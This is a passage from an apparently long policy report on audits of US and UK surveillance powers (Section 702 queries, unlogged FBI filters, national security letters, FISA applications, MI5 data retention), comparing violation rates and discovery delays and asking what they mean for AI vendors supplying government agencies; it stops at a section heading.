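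The inspector general published the review in October 2025, as the 2024 act required. Justice Department lawyers had checked 9,089 queries that the FBI labeled as U.S.-person queries in the year after the act took effect. They found 127 noncompliant, a compliance rate of 98.6 percent. Of those, 68 failed the query standard itself. Staff made typing errors in 37, ran 13 too broadly, and lacked enough facts to justify the search in only 18. Most of the others broke procedural rules, usually because nobody had obtained a lawyer's approval.

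The inspector general concluded that the FBI no longer appeared to be running improper searches on the scale of a few years earlier, but would not declare the problem over after a single year. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reached a similar view in March 2025, although auditors had found that 46 of 396 queries in one FBI division failed the standard.

The inspector general relied on the Justice Department's decisions and did not judge any queries independently. The department's lawyers had no access of their own to the search systems, so they worked from logs that the FBI supplied. The 9,089 therefore excluded searches that the software did not log and searches in which an employee labeled an American as a foreigner. In a separate sample of 10,667 queries labeled as foreign, the lawyers found 64 that were about U.S. persons.

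In March 2026, a month before Section 702 was then due to expire, the government published a fact sheet reporting a compliance rate of 98.9 percent for U.S.-person queries that the FBI had identified and the Justice Department had reviewed. The rate therefore measures how well staff followed the rules when they knew they were searching for an American and the system recorded the search. Compliance did improve for those searches, which is probably the best evidence that the reforms worked. The figure leaves out any search that the FBI's software did not treat as a query.

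### How a filter became a query

In the FBI's main search system, a user who had opened a target's communications could bring up a list of "participants", meaning everyone in contact with the target, with the number of times each appeared in the results. Choosing a name brought up that person's messages.

In the Istanbul example, an agent could open the businessman's account, notice that his sister appeared forty times and click on her name. The agent would be reading an American's messages without having written down a reason or asked a lawyer, and the system would not record the search.

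The FBI had treated the filter as a way to sort results it already had. Justice Department lawyers learned of it around August 2024 and told the court. FISA defines a query as the use of one or more terms to retrieve raw communications. The lawyers concluded that choosing a participant was a query, because the software ran a new search of the raw data with that person's account as the search term. The FBI turned the tool off in early 2025 on the department's instructions.

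Nobody knows how often staff used the filter to look up Americans, because the system kept no record. The department thought most of these searches probably met the query standard, since each was narrower than an earlier lawful search. But a narrower search could still fail the standard. The original search may have been justified by what it could reveal about the businessman, while a search for the sister had to be likely to find information about her that was necessary to national security. The department also thought some of the searches might have involved journalists, politicians or ordinary crimes, but found no evidence that any did.

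The 5,518 queries reported for 2024 therefore exclude an unknown number of searches. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) is right that the reported rise in compliance can't be taken at face value for that period. But its summary omits that the FBI then rebuilt the filter, the Justice Department accepted the new version, and the FBI switched the tool back on later in 2025. The new version recorded each selection as a query and asked the user for the usual reasons and approvals.

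The court was also examining an NSA system that automatically searched Section 702 data using identifiers the agency was monitoring under Executive Order 12333, without confirming that each search met the query standard. The government argued that the NSA's policies kept these searches within the standard, and that suspending them would badly damage its intelligence work. In March 2025 the court found that the information it had received didn't fully support the government's conclusion, and ordered the government to provide more.

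### The secret opinion of March 2026

In April, the Justice Department gave Congress the FISA Court's opinion of 17 March 2026, which is still classified. *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate* (2026), from Senator Ron Wyden's office, reproduces a letter in which the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee confirm the delivery. Wyden has publicly described the opinion's findings only in general terms, but he put the details in a classified letter that other senators could read in a secure room.

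All further details come from news reports. According to the Brennan Center's summary of articles in the New York Times and the Washington Post, the FBI had been using another filtering tool, similar to the one it shut down, without following the rules of the 2024 act. The Justice Department had apparently approved it. The NSA and CIA reportedly use similar tools to search for Americans' messages. *Senators* (2026), a report by the privacy site VPNLab.io, cites WIRED as reporting that the court objected to filters that let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the required approvals, written reasons or records.

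If these reports are accurate, the published 2025 query counts for all three agencies are too low by an unknown amount. The problem would also differ from the one in 2024. The first filter went unnoticed because nobody had thought to treat it as a query. If the Justice Department approved the second, its lawyers had probably considered the issue and decided that the tool did not run queries or that the rules did not apply. The government may have had a serious argument for this, but the public cannot evaluate it while the opinion is secret.

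Efforts to have the opinion published began before Section 702 lapsed. In April, Wyden tried to attach a declassification requirement to a 45-day extension of the law. The American Prospect (2026) reported that Cotton, the committee's chairman, objected. He and Warner instead sent the request for publication that the administration refused.

The 2024 act also requires the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence to review significant FISA Court opinions for public release within 180 days. The director's office released the March 2025 opinion on 12 September 2025, two days before the deadline (ODNI, 2025). The government did not publish the March 2026 opinion by its deadline of 13 September 2026.

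In October, Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff accused the administration of breaking the law. They asked the director, Jay Clayton, and Attorney General Todd Blanche to explain the delay and name the officials responsible by 6 November. EPIC, which had requested the opinion under the Freedom of Information Act in October, sued the director's office on 24 November after receiving no response. As of early December, there were no reports that the opinion had been released.

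### What the filter dispute means for language models

The FBI has considered AI mainly as a way to help staff comply with the rules. Its internal auditors developed a "Query Assistant" that checks a proposed search and rates its risk of breaking the standard. The developers were also exploring machine learning to help staff write their justifications. The inspector general thought written justifications had probably reduced violations by making staff think through the standard before searching. If a model writes a plausible justification for them, staff can skip that thinking, which could undermine one of the more useful reforms.

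The dispute over filters raises the broader question of when a model's own work counts as a query. If an agent gives a model messages that a lawful search has already returned and asks for a summary, the model has probably not run a new query. But suppose the agent connects the model to the database and asks who is helping the businessman, and the model finds the sister's address in his messages and searches for it. By the Justice Department's reasoning about the first filter, that search is a U.S.-person query because the software used an American's account to retrieve raw messages. It would need a written reason and a lawyer's approval beforehand, even though the agent never typed her name and may not know the search happened.

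The FBI's extra protections for Americans apply to search terms likely to identify a U.S. person, such as a name or a phone number. An agent could instead ask the model to find everyone in the messages who seems short of money and willing to carry packages. That request contains no identifying term, even though the answer may be a list of Americans. The general query standard would probably still apply, but the approval and audit rules for U.S.-person queries might not.

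The rebuilt filter suggests that engineers can solve part of this problem. A vendor could design its model to log each search and stop for approval if the search term might belong to an American. To build this, the vendor must know which operations the law treats as queries. The March 2026 opinion reportedly addresses that question, but an AI company bound by an "all lawful uses" clause cannot read it unless the government shares it.

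## What do audits of other surveillance powers show?

Most of the NSA's and FBI's violations came to light because someone in the government reported them. A count of reported violations leaves out any the agency didn't notice. Auditors can get a more complete count by checking case files themselves. The Justice Department's inspector general has done this for two FBI powers outside Section 702: national security letters and FISA orders against individual targets.

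### National security letters

A national security letter is a demand for customer records that the FBI sends to a phone company, bank, internet provider or credit agency without a judge's approval. The FBI can use it to get a list of the numbers someone called or the transfers in a bank account, but not the contents of calls or emails. In the Istanbul example, the bank records showing that the businessman sent his sister $40,000 could have come from such a letter.

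The Patriot Act of 2001 made national security letters much easier to use. The records sought no longer had to concern a foreign power or its agent, but only had to be relevant to an investigation of terrorism or espionage. The heads of the FBI's 56 field offices could also now sign the letters. By the FBI's count, requests rose from about 8,500 in 2000 to about 56,000 in 2004.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of National Security Letters* (2007) reports the results of an audit that Congress ordered. The auditors picked 77 terrorism and counterintelligence files at the New York, Chicago, Philadelphia and San Francisco offices and checked the 293 letters in them, which dated from 2003 through 2005, against the statutes, the Attorney General's guidelines and FBI policy. They found 22 possible violations in 17 of the files. Staff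 had reported none of them to the bureau's lawyers. The entire FBI had reported 26 possible violations for those three years.

The inspector general saw no reason to think that the four offices were unusual. If their rate of possible violations held for the roughly 44,000 letters that the FBI's database recorded in terrorism and counterintelligence cases, there would have been about 3,300. This estimate is rough because the auditors chose the files by judgment instead of at random.

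Many of the 22 were minor. In ten, the company made the mistake, for example by sending records for the wrong number or for extra weeks. In seven others, the FBI was entitled to the records, but its paperwork was wrong and three levels of review missed the error. Two were among the most serious the auditors saw. In a counterintelligence case, agents demanded full credit reports, which the law allowed only in terrorism cases. The inspector general found no intentional violations and blamed confusion about the different statutes. Staff were also unsure what they had to report, because the FBI issued no comprehensive guidance until November 2006, five years after the Patriot Act.

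Congress had also been getting inaccurate figures. The case files contained 17 percent more letters than the FBI's database recorded for those cases, and the inspector general estimated that the database was missing about 8,850 requests, or 6 percent of the total. In some categories, the database also listed the person under investigation as a non-U.S. person by default, so it understated how many Americans the FBI was investigating this way.

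### The phone companies and the "exigent letters"

The auditors found that a unit at FBI headquarters had bypassed national security letters. Between March 2003 and December 2005, it sent at least 739 "exigent letters" to three telephone companies that had contracts with the bureau, asking for records on about 3,000 phone numbers. The exigent letters cited an emergency and stated that the FBI had already submitted subpoenas to federal prosecutors. The auditors examined 25 of them and could not confirm that any of the subpoenas had been submitted. None of the people who signed the letters had the authority to sign a national security letter, and many of the requests involved no emergency. An FBI lawyer who learned of the practice in late 2004 thought it broke the law. The bureau's lawyers spent almost two years advising the unit to change it.

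The phone companies were in much the same position as an AI vendor that has accepted an "all lawful uses" clause. Their contracts required the FBI to serve legal papers before it got any records, and in the exigent letters the FBI assured the companies that the papers were on the way. The FBI did not log whether the papers ever arrived and left the companies to keep track.

One university did refuse a national security letter. FBI agents in North Carolina, investigating whether a man had been involved in the London bombings of July 2005, demanded his admission applications, housing information and campus health records under a law that covers phone and internet records. The university produced the records only after the FBI served a grand jury subpoena. It was able to refuse the letter because it could see what the FBI wanted and compare the request with the statute.

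### What changed after 2007

The FBI called national security letters "an indispensable investigative tool" in its *Response to DOJ Inspector General's Report* (2007), released the same day as the audit. The bureau then banned exigent letters, required mandatory training and independent legal review, and built a new system to track requests. It also checked a random 10 percent of its national security investigations from 2003 through 2006. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reviewed those checks in three field offices for *A Review of the FBI's Use of National Security Letters* (2008) and identified possible violations that the FBI's inspectors had missed. It still concluded that the bureau had made significant progress.

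FBI staff reported 84 possible violations for 2006, more than three times the total they had reported for the previous three years. The increase probably came from staff finally receiving guidance on what to report, though the bureau may have broken the rules more often that year. A rise in self-reported violations can therefore mean that an agency is paying more attention.

### The Carter Page applications

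Because the target of an individual FISA order isn't there to dispute the facts, the FISA Court depends on the FBI's accuracy. In 2000 the court complained about errors in 75 applications from terrorism investigations, and in 2001 the FBI adopted the "Woods Procedures". These require the agent on the case to keep a file of documents that support each factual statement in the application, and a supervisor to check the file and sign off on it.

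These checks failed in the surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to the 2016 Trump campaign. In December 2019 the inspector general identified 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications, as Lucas reported for NPR. The FBI relied on reports from Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer, and overstated how reliable his earlier information had been. The procedures required the agent who handled Steele to approve that description, but nobody asked him, and he told the inspector general he would have rejected it. The FBI also kept using Steele's information in renewal applications after his main source contradicted it on several critical points.

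The government wiretapped an American citizen under four orders from the FISA Court. The Justice Department later conceded that at least two of the applications for those orders had not established probable cause.

### The audit of 29 applications

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) examined ordinary cases to find out whether the Page case was an anomaly. Auditors visited eight field offices and selected 29 of the 3,399 applications the FBI had filed to surveil U.S. persons in fiscal years 2015 through 2019. The FBI could not find the original supporting file for four of them. The auditors found apparent errors or poorly supported facts in all of the other 25, with an average of about 20 problems per application.

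The FISA Court then ordered the Justice Department to examine the same 29 applications. The department reported 209 errors in 27 of them and judged four of the errors to be material, meaning they could have influenced the court's decision.

| Type of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 4 | The application cited a target's support for an organization but left out evidence that he was trying to provoke the police |
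| Differed from the source document | 93 | The application named a country of concern that the target had returned from, when he had been on another continent |
| Wrong date | 42 | A review of records took place in July 2015, not November |
| Typing error | 38 | "Will be ready" in place of "I'll be ready" |
| No supporting document | 17 | The application attributed information to a target's relative without evidence that the relative had provided it |
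| Wrong source named | 15 | Information from an informant appeared as the result of a social media search |

Under 2 percent of the errors were material, but they affected three of the 29 applications. The department concluded that none of them undermined probable cause. A commentator on Lawfare described the findings as mostly technical mistakes that had not affected any court decision. The FBI made a similar argument after checking the first 14 applications and counting 64 errors among about 2,651 factual statements.

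This defense is partly reasonable, since a typing error doesn't violate anyone's rights. But the Justice Department, not the inspector general, judged which errors were material, and it was judging applications that it had filed itself. It classified the mistake about the target's travel as immaterial. In 30 instances, FBI field staff denied that a problem was an error and the department's lawyers overruled them. One of these was a material omission that the field office had dismissed as "subjective".

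The audit also could not have detected some of the worst failures in the Page case, because it checked whether documents supported the statements in an application but did not look for relevant facts the FBI had left out. An application can mislead a judge even if every statement in it is documented. Justice Department lawyers did not begin checking samples of applications for missing facts until May 2020.

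The FBI and the department already had their own accuracy reviews. The inspector general examined 34 reports from those reviews and counted about 390 problems, none of which the reviewers had called material. The department's lawyers used to tell field offices in advance which applications they would check, but have since stopped.

After the four files in the sample were found to be missing, the FBI inventoried more than 7,000 applications and found that at least 183 supporting files, including those four, were missing or incomplete. It told the court that it had accounted for every file but did not say how many it had needed to rebuild.

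The FBI accepted the inspector general's recommendations and pointed out that all 29 applications predated the 40-plus corrective actions its director ordered after the Page report. Since July 2021, the agents working on a case have also had to swear to the facts in its application, which a manager at headquarters used to do. The audit can't show whether these reforms worked, because it covered only earlier applications.

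### Phone locations bought by Homeland Security

The agencies hold that they may buy location data without a warrant, but other rules still apply to the purchase. Under the E-Government Act of 2002, an agency must complete a privacy impact assessment, a written study of how a system will handle personal information, before it buys such technology. In September 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that Customs and Border Protection (CBP), Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the Secret Service had bought and used phone-location data without following that law or the department's own privacy policies. The auditors identified nine contracts for access to two databases in fiscal years 2019 and 2020, according to FedScoop's *ICE pursuing privacy approvals related to controversial phone location data*.

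These findings concern steps the agencies should have taken before using the data, so they do not provide a rate of improper searches comparable to the one in the FBI audits. They do show that agencies broke rules even where the government believed it needed no warrant. An AI company analyzing the data for ICE could have received an honest assurance that buying it was legal, even though ICE had skipped a step that a different statute required.

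The inspector general recommended that ICE stop using the data until it had an approved assessment. ICE refused at first, and the department defended the data as important to its work. FedScoop reported that ICE later began seeking approval. Members of Congress have since asked the inspector general to investigate purchases of location data again.

The GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, has more recently reviewed how the same three agencies use technologies such as drones and license-plate readers in public places, where officers don't necessarily need a warrant. It examined whether the agencies had policies to protect privacy and to assess the technology for bias. Officers can ignore good policies, so this kind of review provides little evidence of how often immigration officers exceed their legal limits. Auditors would have to check individual searches to find that out.

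### MI5's unlawful data

MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, did not delete data when it should have. British law lets MI5 obtain data in bulk, including records of communications and datasets about people who are mostly not under suspicion. A minister may issue a warrant for this only if there are satisfactory safeguards for storing, reviewing and deleting the data.

Two campaign groups, Liberty and Privacy International, took MI5 to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a special court that hears complaints about surveillance. During the case, MI5 conceded that it had not followed the safeguards between 2016 and 2019, according to 11KBW (2023), the chambers of two of the government's barristers. In *Liberty and Privacy International v Security Service* (2023), the tribunal found that MI5 had held large amounts of data unlawfully since late 2014, because at least one of its computer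 systems lacked proper controls on how long data stayed there, according to a summary of the ruling by barristers at Brick Court Chambers (2023).

The panel also ruled that successive home secretaries had acted unlawfully over the warrants. Computer Weekly's *MI5 unlawfully collected and held millions of people's data* reports that MI5 kept applying for warrants while people inside the service knew about the problem, and that the Home Office kept granting them despite information that MI5 was operating outside the law. Privacy International's *Landmark ruling exposes years of rule breaking by MI5* accuses the home secretaries of ignoring "obvious red flags". Privacy International was a party to the case, but the ruling against the home secretaries supports the substance of its complaint.

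Suella Braverman, then home secretary, played down the ruling. Euronews (2023) reported that she blamed "widespread corporate failings" between her department and MI5 and called them historic. She stressed that MI5 had been entitled to obtain the data and had kept only a small part of it too long. The panel rejected a broader claim that the safeguards in British surveillance law were ineffective. It refused to cancel any warrants or make MI5 delete the unlawfully held data because it said this would badly damage national security.

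The tribunal found that MI5 had breached its duty of candor, which requires a public body to be open with the court. This put earlier judgments in doubt. The claimant in a long-running case about bulk data asked the tribunal to reopen findings of fact from 2016 and 2018, according to Singh and Lieven, the judges who heard the application. Britain requires a minister's approval for these warrants, while the FISA Court's judges approve Section 702 surveillance, but in both systems agencies obtained approval by giving an inaccurate picture of their own compliance.

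### How selection affects these findings

People tend to investigate surveillance powers when they already suspect a problem. Congress ordered the review of national security letters after greatly expanding the FBI's power to issue them. The Page investigation followed a political fight over the 2016 election, and campaigners sued MI5. The Page applications and MI5's storage system are therefore not good evidence of typical practice. The two FBI file audits are more representative, because the auditors did not pick files with known errors. The sample in the FISA audit also roughly matched the mix of terrorism and counterintelligence cases, but the auditors warned that they could not project the results from its 29 applications to the rest.

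Other biases make the problem look smaller than it is. Auditors can check only the records an agency has kept, and the FBI had lost some of its data on national security letters and some of the files behind its FISA applications. File audits are also much better at catching mistakes than lies. The 2007 auditors found no intentional violations, but an agent who invented a plausible reason for a letter would have left a file that looked complete.

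## How often were legal limits exceeded?

Published rates at which American agencies broke surveillance rules range from 0.05 percent to 100 percent. Both figures are sound, but they measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless.

### Why no single rate is possible

The rate of violations or errors depends heavily on what an auditor counts, so an agency and its critics can cite very different figures that are both accurate. The 2007 review of national security letters found 22 possible violations in 293 letters, or about 7.5 percent, but those violations affected 17 of the 77 case files, or 22 percent. The gap is wider for FISA applications. The FBI found 64 errors among about 2,651 factual statements in 14 applications, or 2.4 percent, while the inspector general's auditors found problems in every application they could check.

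Counts also include only the breaches that somebody noticed. From 2003 through 2005, the FBI reported 26 possible violations involving national security letters, while its database recorded about 44,000 letters in terrorism and counterintelligence cases. That rate, 0.06 percent, is less than a hundredth of what the auditors found in the files. Staff had little guidance then, but self-reporting still finds few violations. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, three FBI field offices reported four noncompliant queries about U.S. persons in the year after April 2024, while Justice Department lawyers found 127. Perhaps staff saw little reason to report mistakes when they knew the lawyers would check every query.

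The rate of violations often can't be calculated because no total is available. The NSA's leaked audit counted 2,776 incidents in a year but didn't give the number of operations. The last public figure for Section 702 collection, more than 250 million internet transactions a year, dates from 2011. Goitein (2026), in *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein*, estimates that the number is now closer to a billion and notes that the government has refused lawmakers' requests for a rough count of Americans' messages.

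Even the known incidents are mostly unpublished. *FISA Section 702 Noncompliance Records* (Eddington, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, for FBI records covering June 2023 to August 2024. The FBI indicated that it might hold 39,650 pages and planned to release 128 in the first month. At that pace, releasing them all would take about 26 years. Some pages may be duplicates, and the page count is a poor measure of the number of violations.

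The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Unit | Breaches | Total | Rate | Period | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA alert list | phone numbers on the list | 15,900 | 17,835 | 89% | January 2009 | NSA, reporting to the court |
| NSA upstream collection | bundles containing a wholly domestic message | 10 | 5,081 | 0.2% | first half of 2011 | NSA, after the court pressed for details |
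| NSA internal audit | incidents of all kinds | 2,776 | not public | none | year before May 2012 | NSA; the audit leaked |
| NSA targeting, Section 702 | errors per monitored account or number | not public | not public | 0.05–0.11% | December 2019–May 2022 | NSA reports, with Justice Department and ODNI review |
| FBI queries of all kinds | queries reviewed | 994 | 13,223 | 7.5% | December 2021–May 2022 | Justice Department |
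| FBI queries in the 2022 court opinion | improper queries | over 278,000 | no matching total | none | news reports differ | Justice Department reviews |
| FBI queries about U.S. persons | logged queries | 127 | 9,089 | 1.4% | April 2024–April 2025 | Justice Department |
| National security letters | letters | 22 | 293 | 7.5% | 2003–2005 | inspector general |
| FISA applications, any problem | applications | 25 | 25 | 100% | fiscal 2015–2019 | inspector general |
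| FISA applications, material error | applications | 3 | 29 | 10% | fiscal 2015–2019 | Justice Department |
| Phone-location purchases | Homeland Security agencies | 3 | 3 | 100% | fiscal 2019–2020 | inspector general |

Only three rows come from an inspector general. The Justice Department's lawyers are outside the FBI but represent it before the FISA Court, so their reviews fall between self-reporting and a fully independent audit.

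### The government's semiannual assessments

The lowest rates come from assessments of how the agencies have followed the Section 702 rules. Specialists from the Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) carry out the reviews, and the Attorney General and the Director must send the assessments to the FISA Court and Congress at least every six months. ODNI's *28th Semiannual Assessment of Compliance with Procedures and Guidelines* (2025) gives figures for five periods.

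| Six months ending | NSA targeting error rate | FBI queries reviewed | FBI query incidents | FBI query error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 0.10% | 187,501 | 1,536 | 0.8% |
| November 2020 | 0.05% | 56,576 | 1,266 | 2.2% |
| May 2021 | 0.11% | 58,906 | 207 | 0.4% |
| November 2021 | 0.11% | 2,519,931 | 81,289 | 3.2% |
| May 2022 | 0.10% | 13,223 | 994 | 7.5% |

The NSA rate divides targeting errors by the average number of accounts and phone numbers under surveillance on a given day. If the NSA took too long to stop monitoring the Istanbul businessman's email after he flew to Chicago, the rate would include that delay, but it would not include an improper search for his sister, because she was never a target. The rate also would not have shown the 2011 bundles, because the equipment was collecting around properly chosen targets.

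Within those limits, the record is good. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) puts targeting compliance from June 2021 to November 2024 at at least 99.82 percent for the NSA and 99.96 percent for the FBI. Even a low error rate can mean many errors. The government had 291,824 targets in 2024. If the NSA monitored about that many accounts on an average day, an error rate of 0.1 percent would produce roughly 290 errors every six months. The actual number of accounts is secret, and one target can use several.

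The FBI's rates are much harder to interpret. In the half-year to May 2022, the error rate rose from 3.2 to 7.5 percent although the number of incidents fell sharply. The previous period's total had included nearly two million queries from batch jobs that followed the rules. Without those jobs, its error rate would have been roughly 15 percent, and the next period would have looked like an improvement. The 7.5 percent also overstates the harm, because 371 of the 994 incidents were searches for foreigners that staff had labeled as searches for Americans, which gave the foreigners extra protection.

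The rates also depend on how closely reviewers checked. The FBI's query error rate fell from 36.59 percent in the second half of 2019 to 0.82 percent in the six months to May 2020. ODNI conceded that its team could not tell how much of the drop in recorded incidents across all the agencies was due to fewer breaches and how much to the loss of on-site reviews during the pandemic. When those reviews resumed, reviewers found many FBI violations from the pandemic months, which were then counted in later periods.

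One analyst's errors can also change the figure substantially. The government's assessment for the six months to May 2024 put the FBI's rate at 5.29 percent, or 1.61 percent with a single analyst's errors excluded. The Board's staff concluded that valid comparisons over time are difficult and that the audits of every logged U.S.-person query, which began in 2024, will provide a better baseline.

ODNI's *Release of the 19th Joint Assessment of Section 702 Compliance* called the traditional overall incident rate "imperfect" and added the NSA targeting rate beside it. The assessments also come out late. ODNI (2025) released the one for June to November 2022 in July 2025, so a company consulting the newest assessment that summer would have read about conduct more than two and a half years old.

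### What 98.9 percent compliance means

*Section 702 By the Numbers* reports that the FBI ran 7,413 queries about U.S. persons in 2025 and that such queries had a compliance rate of 98.9 percent. At that rate, about 80 of the queries would have broken a rule. This estimate is approximate because the fact sheet gives no period for the compliance rate, and the total counts each search term once, however often staff used it.

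Most of the 80 noncompliant queries would be minor violations. In the year the inspector general reviewed, staff lacked enough facts to justify the search in 18 of 127 noncompliant queries. The same proportion would give about a dozen such searches in 2025. The NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center used another 7,724 U.S.-person search terms that year, and the FBI's noncompliance rate does not apply to them.

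The 1.1 percent excludes searches made with unlogged filters. Nobody has published how many of these searches there were, so the table below uses invented numbers to show how much they could matter. An unlogged search for an American would also have lacked a lawyer's approval and a written reason, so each one broke a procedural rule. Only some would have failed the query standard. The last column assumes that 5 percent did, compared with 0.7 percent of logged searches in the year the inspector general reviewed.

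| Hypothetical unlogged searches for Americans | Share of all searches breaking any rule | Share failing the query standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 1.3% |
| 7,413 (as many as logged) | 51% | 2.9% |
| 50,000 | 87% | 4.5% |

The Board's staff think the privacy risk from the first filter was probably minimal, because its results would largely have overlapped with those of the broader search before it. If so, the last column is the better measure of harm, and its rate would stay in single digits even with a large number of unlogged searches. The middle column better shows whether the safeguards worked, and its rate passes 10 percent with fewer than 1,000 unlogged searches. That is an average of less than one per person, since between 1,500 and 2,500 people at the agency searched Section 702 data in the year after the 2024 reforms.

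### Why 278,000 improper queries give no rate

Dividing the 278,000 improper queries by the FBI's total for a single year does not give a reliable rate. The 2021 total of 2,964,643 gives a plausible 9.4 percent, but the 2020 total gives 33 percent and the 2022 total gives an impossible 233 percent.

The count of improper queries does not correspond to a single year and includes only those that reviewers found, whereas the yearly totals cover every recorded query about a U.S. person. The count may also include queries about foreigners and queries that were proper by themselves. According to the Board's staff, reviewers treat a whole batch job as noncompliant when one term in it fails the standard. In the staff's example, if two phone numbers in a list of fifty fail, reviewers count fifty violations.

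The yearly query totals are also a weak denominator for a violation rate. The Board's staff counted 3,171,012 U.S.-person queries in the first half of 2021, more than ODNI's total for the whole year, presumably because the two counts treat repeated searches differently. Almost all of those queries came from several batch jobs run by a single user. Without those jobs, the 2021 rate would have looked several times worse, even if the same number of searches had broken the rules.

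A violation rate is valid only if the violations and the total are counted from the same set of reviewed queries. The semiannual assessments count them this way, which is their main advantage over the figures cited in political debate.

### Measures that fit a vendor's decision

An AI company usually cares more about whether its model will become part of a program that is unlawful in its normal operation than about the share of searches that break a rule. One way to estimate that risk is to count the major programs that have been in systemic breach at some point. A breach is systemic here if a court, an inspector general or the agency itself found a failure in how the program routinely ran, rather than scattered mistakes.

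Public findings are detailed enough to judge seven American programs or powers: the NSA's internet metadata program, its bulk phone records program, the call-records program that replaced them, Section 702, national security letters, individual FISA orders, and Homeland Security's purchases of phone locations. All seven were in systemic breach at some point. Individual FISA orders are the most debatable case, because most of the errors were immaterial and the audit tested compliance with the FBI's own procedures. The seven exclude President Bush's warrantless wiretapping because the dispute there was over whether the program was legal at all.

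This list is biased because findings tend to become public when something has gone wrong. The public has seen far less about collection under Executive Order 12333 or the Pentagon's data purchases. If both had clean records, and individual FISA orders did not count, the share that exceeded legal limits would be six of nine. The best estimate is therefore between two-thirds and all. Nine broad categories can't support anything more precise, and a program that failed once may have run properly for most of its existence.

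The other useful measure is the time between the start of a breach and its discovery by someone in a position to object.

| Breach | Start | Discovery | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI exigent letters | March 2003 | an FBI lawyer, late 2004 | under 2 years |
| Phone-records alert list | May 2006 | FISA Court, January 2009 | 2 years 8 months |
| Upstream bundles | 2008 or earlier | FISA Court, May 2011 | about 3 years or more |
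| Excess internet metadata | 2004 | NSA lawyers, after August 2009 | about 5 years |
| Faulty call records | 2015 or later | NSA analysts, early 2018 | up to about 2 years |
| Prohibited upstream searches | after 2011 | NSA, about the start of 2016 | up to about 4 years |
| Unlogged FBI filter | not public | Justice Department, August 2024 | unknown |

In the four cases with a reasonably clear start, discovery typically took about three years. The list leaves out small errors that agencies caught within days, which makes discovery look slower than it usually is. It also leaves out undiscovered breaches, which have the longest delays.

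Three of those four breaches went undiscovered for more than two years, the term of the agreement that Anthropic signed with the Pentagon in 2025. A vendor could have completed such a contract, and perhaps renewed it, before anyone in the government objected. The public usually found out even later. The alert list began in 2006, for example, but the government did not start declassifying the court's opinions until 2013.

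### Are the low rates reassuring?

Defenders of the system can cite a long run of targeting error rates below 0.2 percent and a sharp fall in improper FBI searches. The Board's staff note that at least three people now check each U.S.-person query that the FBI identifies, one before the search and two afterward. The staff conclude that the 2024 reforms have improved compliance and that the program's safeguards are robust. Self-reporting also brought the NSA's worst failures to the court, though slowly.

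In their daily work, analysts and agents mostly follow a rule when they understand it and the software records what they do, and their violations tend to be typing errors or missing paperwork.

Critics focus on the large failures. Goitein told senators that agencies have "repeatedly, and in some cases systemically" violated the limits on collecting, keeping, searching and sharing data. Incident rates miss the worst of these violations, in which engineers or lawyers misunderstood a rule or a system, the mistake became routine, and nobody recorded it as a violation. For example, the NSA's daily comparison of phone records with the alert list would not have raised any incident rate in 2007, because the agency did not yet regard it as a breach. The inspector general acknowledged the same weakness in the FBI's figures, which later court rulings can change retroactively.

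Both accounts can therefore be right. The critics' account is more relevant to a vendor, because the vendor's model would be part of the system that everyone uses. A wrong assumption built into that system would affect every search but might not change the compliance rate.

Defenders can reasonably reply that the failures have become less serious. The alert list involved a database of nearly all Americans' phone calls, while the 2024 filter narrowed searches that were often lawful to begin with. The secret opinion of March 2026 will be an important test of this claim. In announcing its lawsuit, EPIC called what the opinion describes "major compliance problems."

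The recent improvement also depends on checks that may not last. The legal requirement to audit every U.S.-person query was due to end by 20 April 2026. The inspector general recommended that the Justice Department continue the audits, and the FBI replied that it would keep working with the department on them. But the FBI's audit office had more than a dozen vacancies, lost its senior post in 2025, and expected to lose half its remaining workforce when a contract ended in 2026. The Board had too few members to vote on its April report, so it published the report as the work of its staff.

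### How far the record applies to AI tools

These rates will probably not carry over to AI, because they count queries that people choose to run. A model working as an agent might run hundreds of searches to answer one question. Reviewers would have to decide whether to count that as one query or hundreds, and their choice could change a compliance rate by a factor of 100. Batch jobs already let one person run more queries than the rest of the FBI in 2021.

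Several systemic breaches began when software did something that the people writing the rules had not foreseen, such as collecting a whole webmail page or searching Section 702 data by default. Language models will create more of these situations than a filter did, since users can ask them for almost anything in ordinary words. It seems reasonable to expect at least as many systemic breaches as in the past, some of which agencies will again take years to notice.

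Better software could shorten the delay in finding breaches. FBI staff described the main system they use to search Section 702 data as "clunky" and "brittle", and its age has kept the bureau from adding some compliance tools. The FBI plans to replace it but has set no precise date. In 2024 Congress ordered a study of technology that could monitor searches in near-real time, and the Director of National Intelligence delivered the study in July 2025. A modern system that logged every action a model took and immediately flagged doubtful ones might catch in a day the kind of breach that took the NSA years to find. It would still miss a breach if its designers had misread the rule.

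Historical evidence is scarcest where the Pentagon may use AI most freely. Nearly all the detailed findings concern surveillance that a court supervised or that Congress had ordered an inspector general to examine. No judge receives compliance reports on the analysis of purchased data or of messages collected under Executive Order 12333. The NSA reports violations in these areas to the Intelligence Oversight Board, whose findings the public rarely sees.

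## Would a vendor learn of unlawful use, and could it stop it?

To stop an unlawful use, an AI company must learn of it and have some power to act. Suppose a combatant command holds the Ohio sister's messages to her brother in Istanbul. Its minimization procedures required it to delete them after five years because nobody had found any intelligence value in them, but a software fault stopped the deletions. An analyst now asks a language model to summarize everything she wrote about her brother's business. He has a genuine foreign intelligence purpose and thinks he is following the rules, but the request breaks them because the command should no longer have the messages. In many of the breaches in the official record, staff likewise acted in good faith while using a system that was violating a rule.

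### What OpenAI could see

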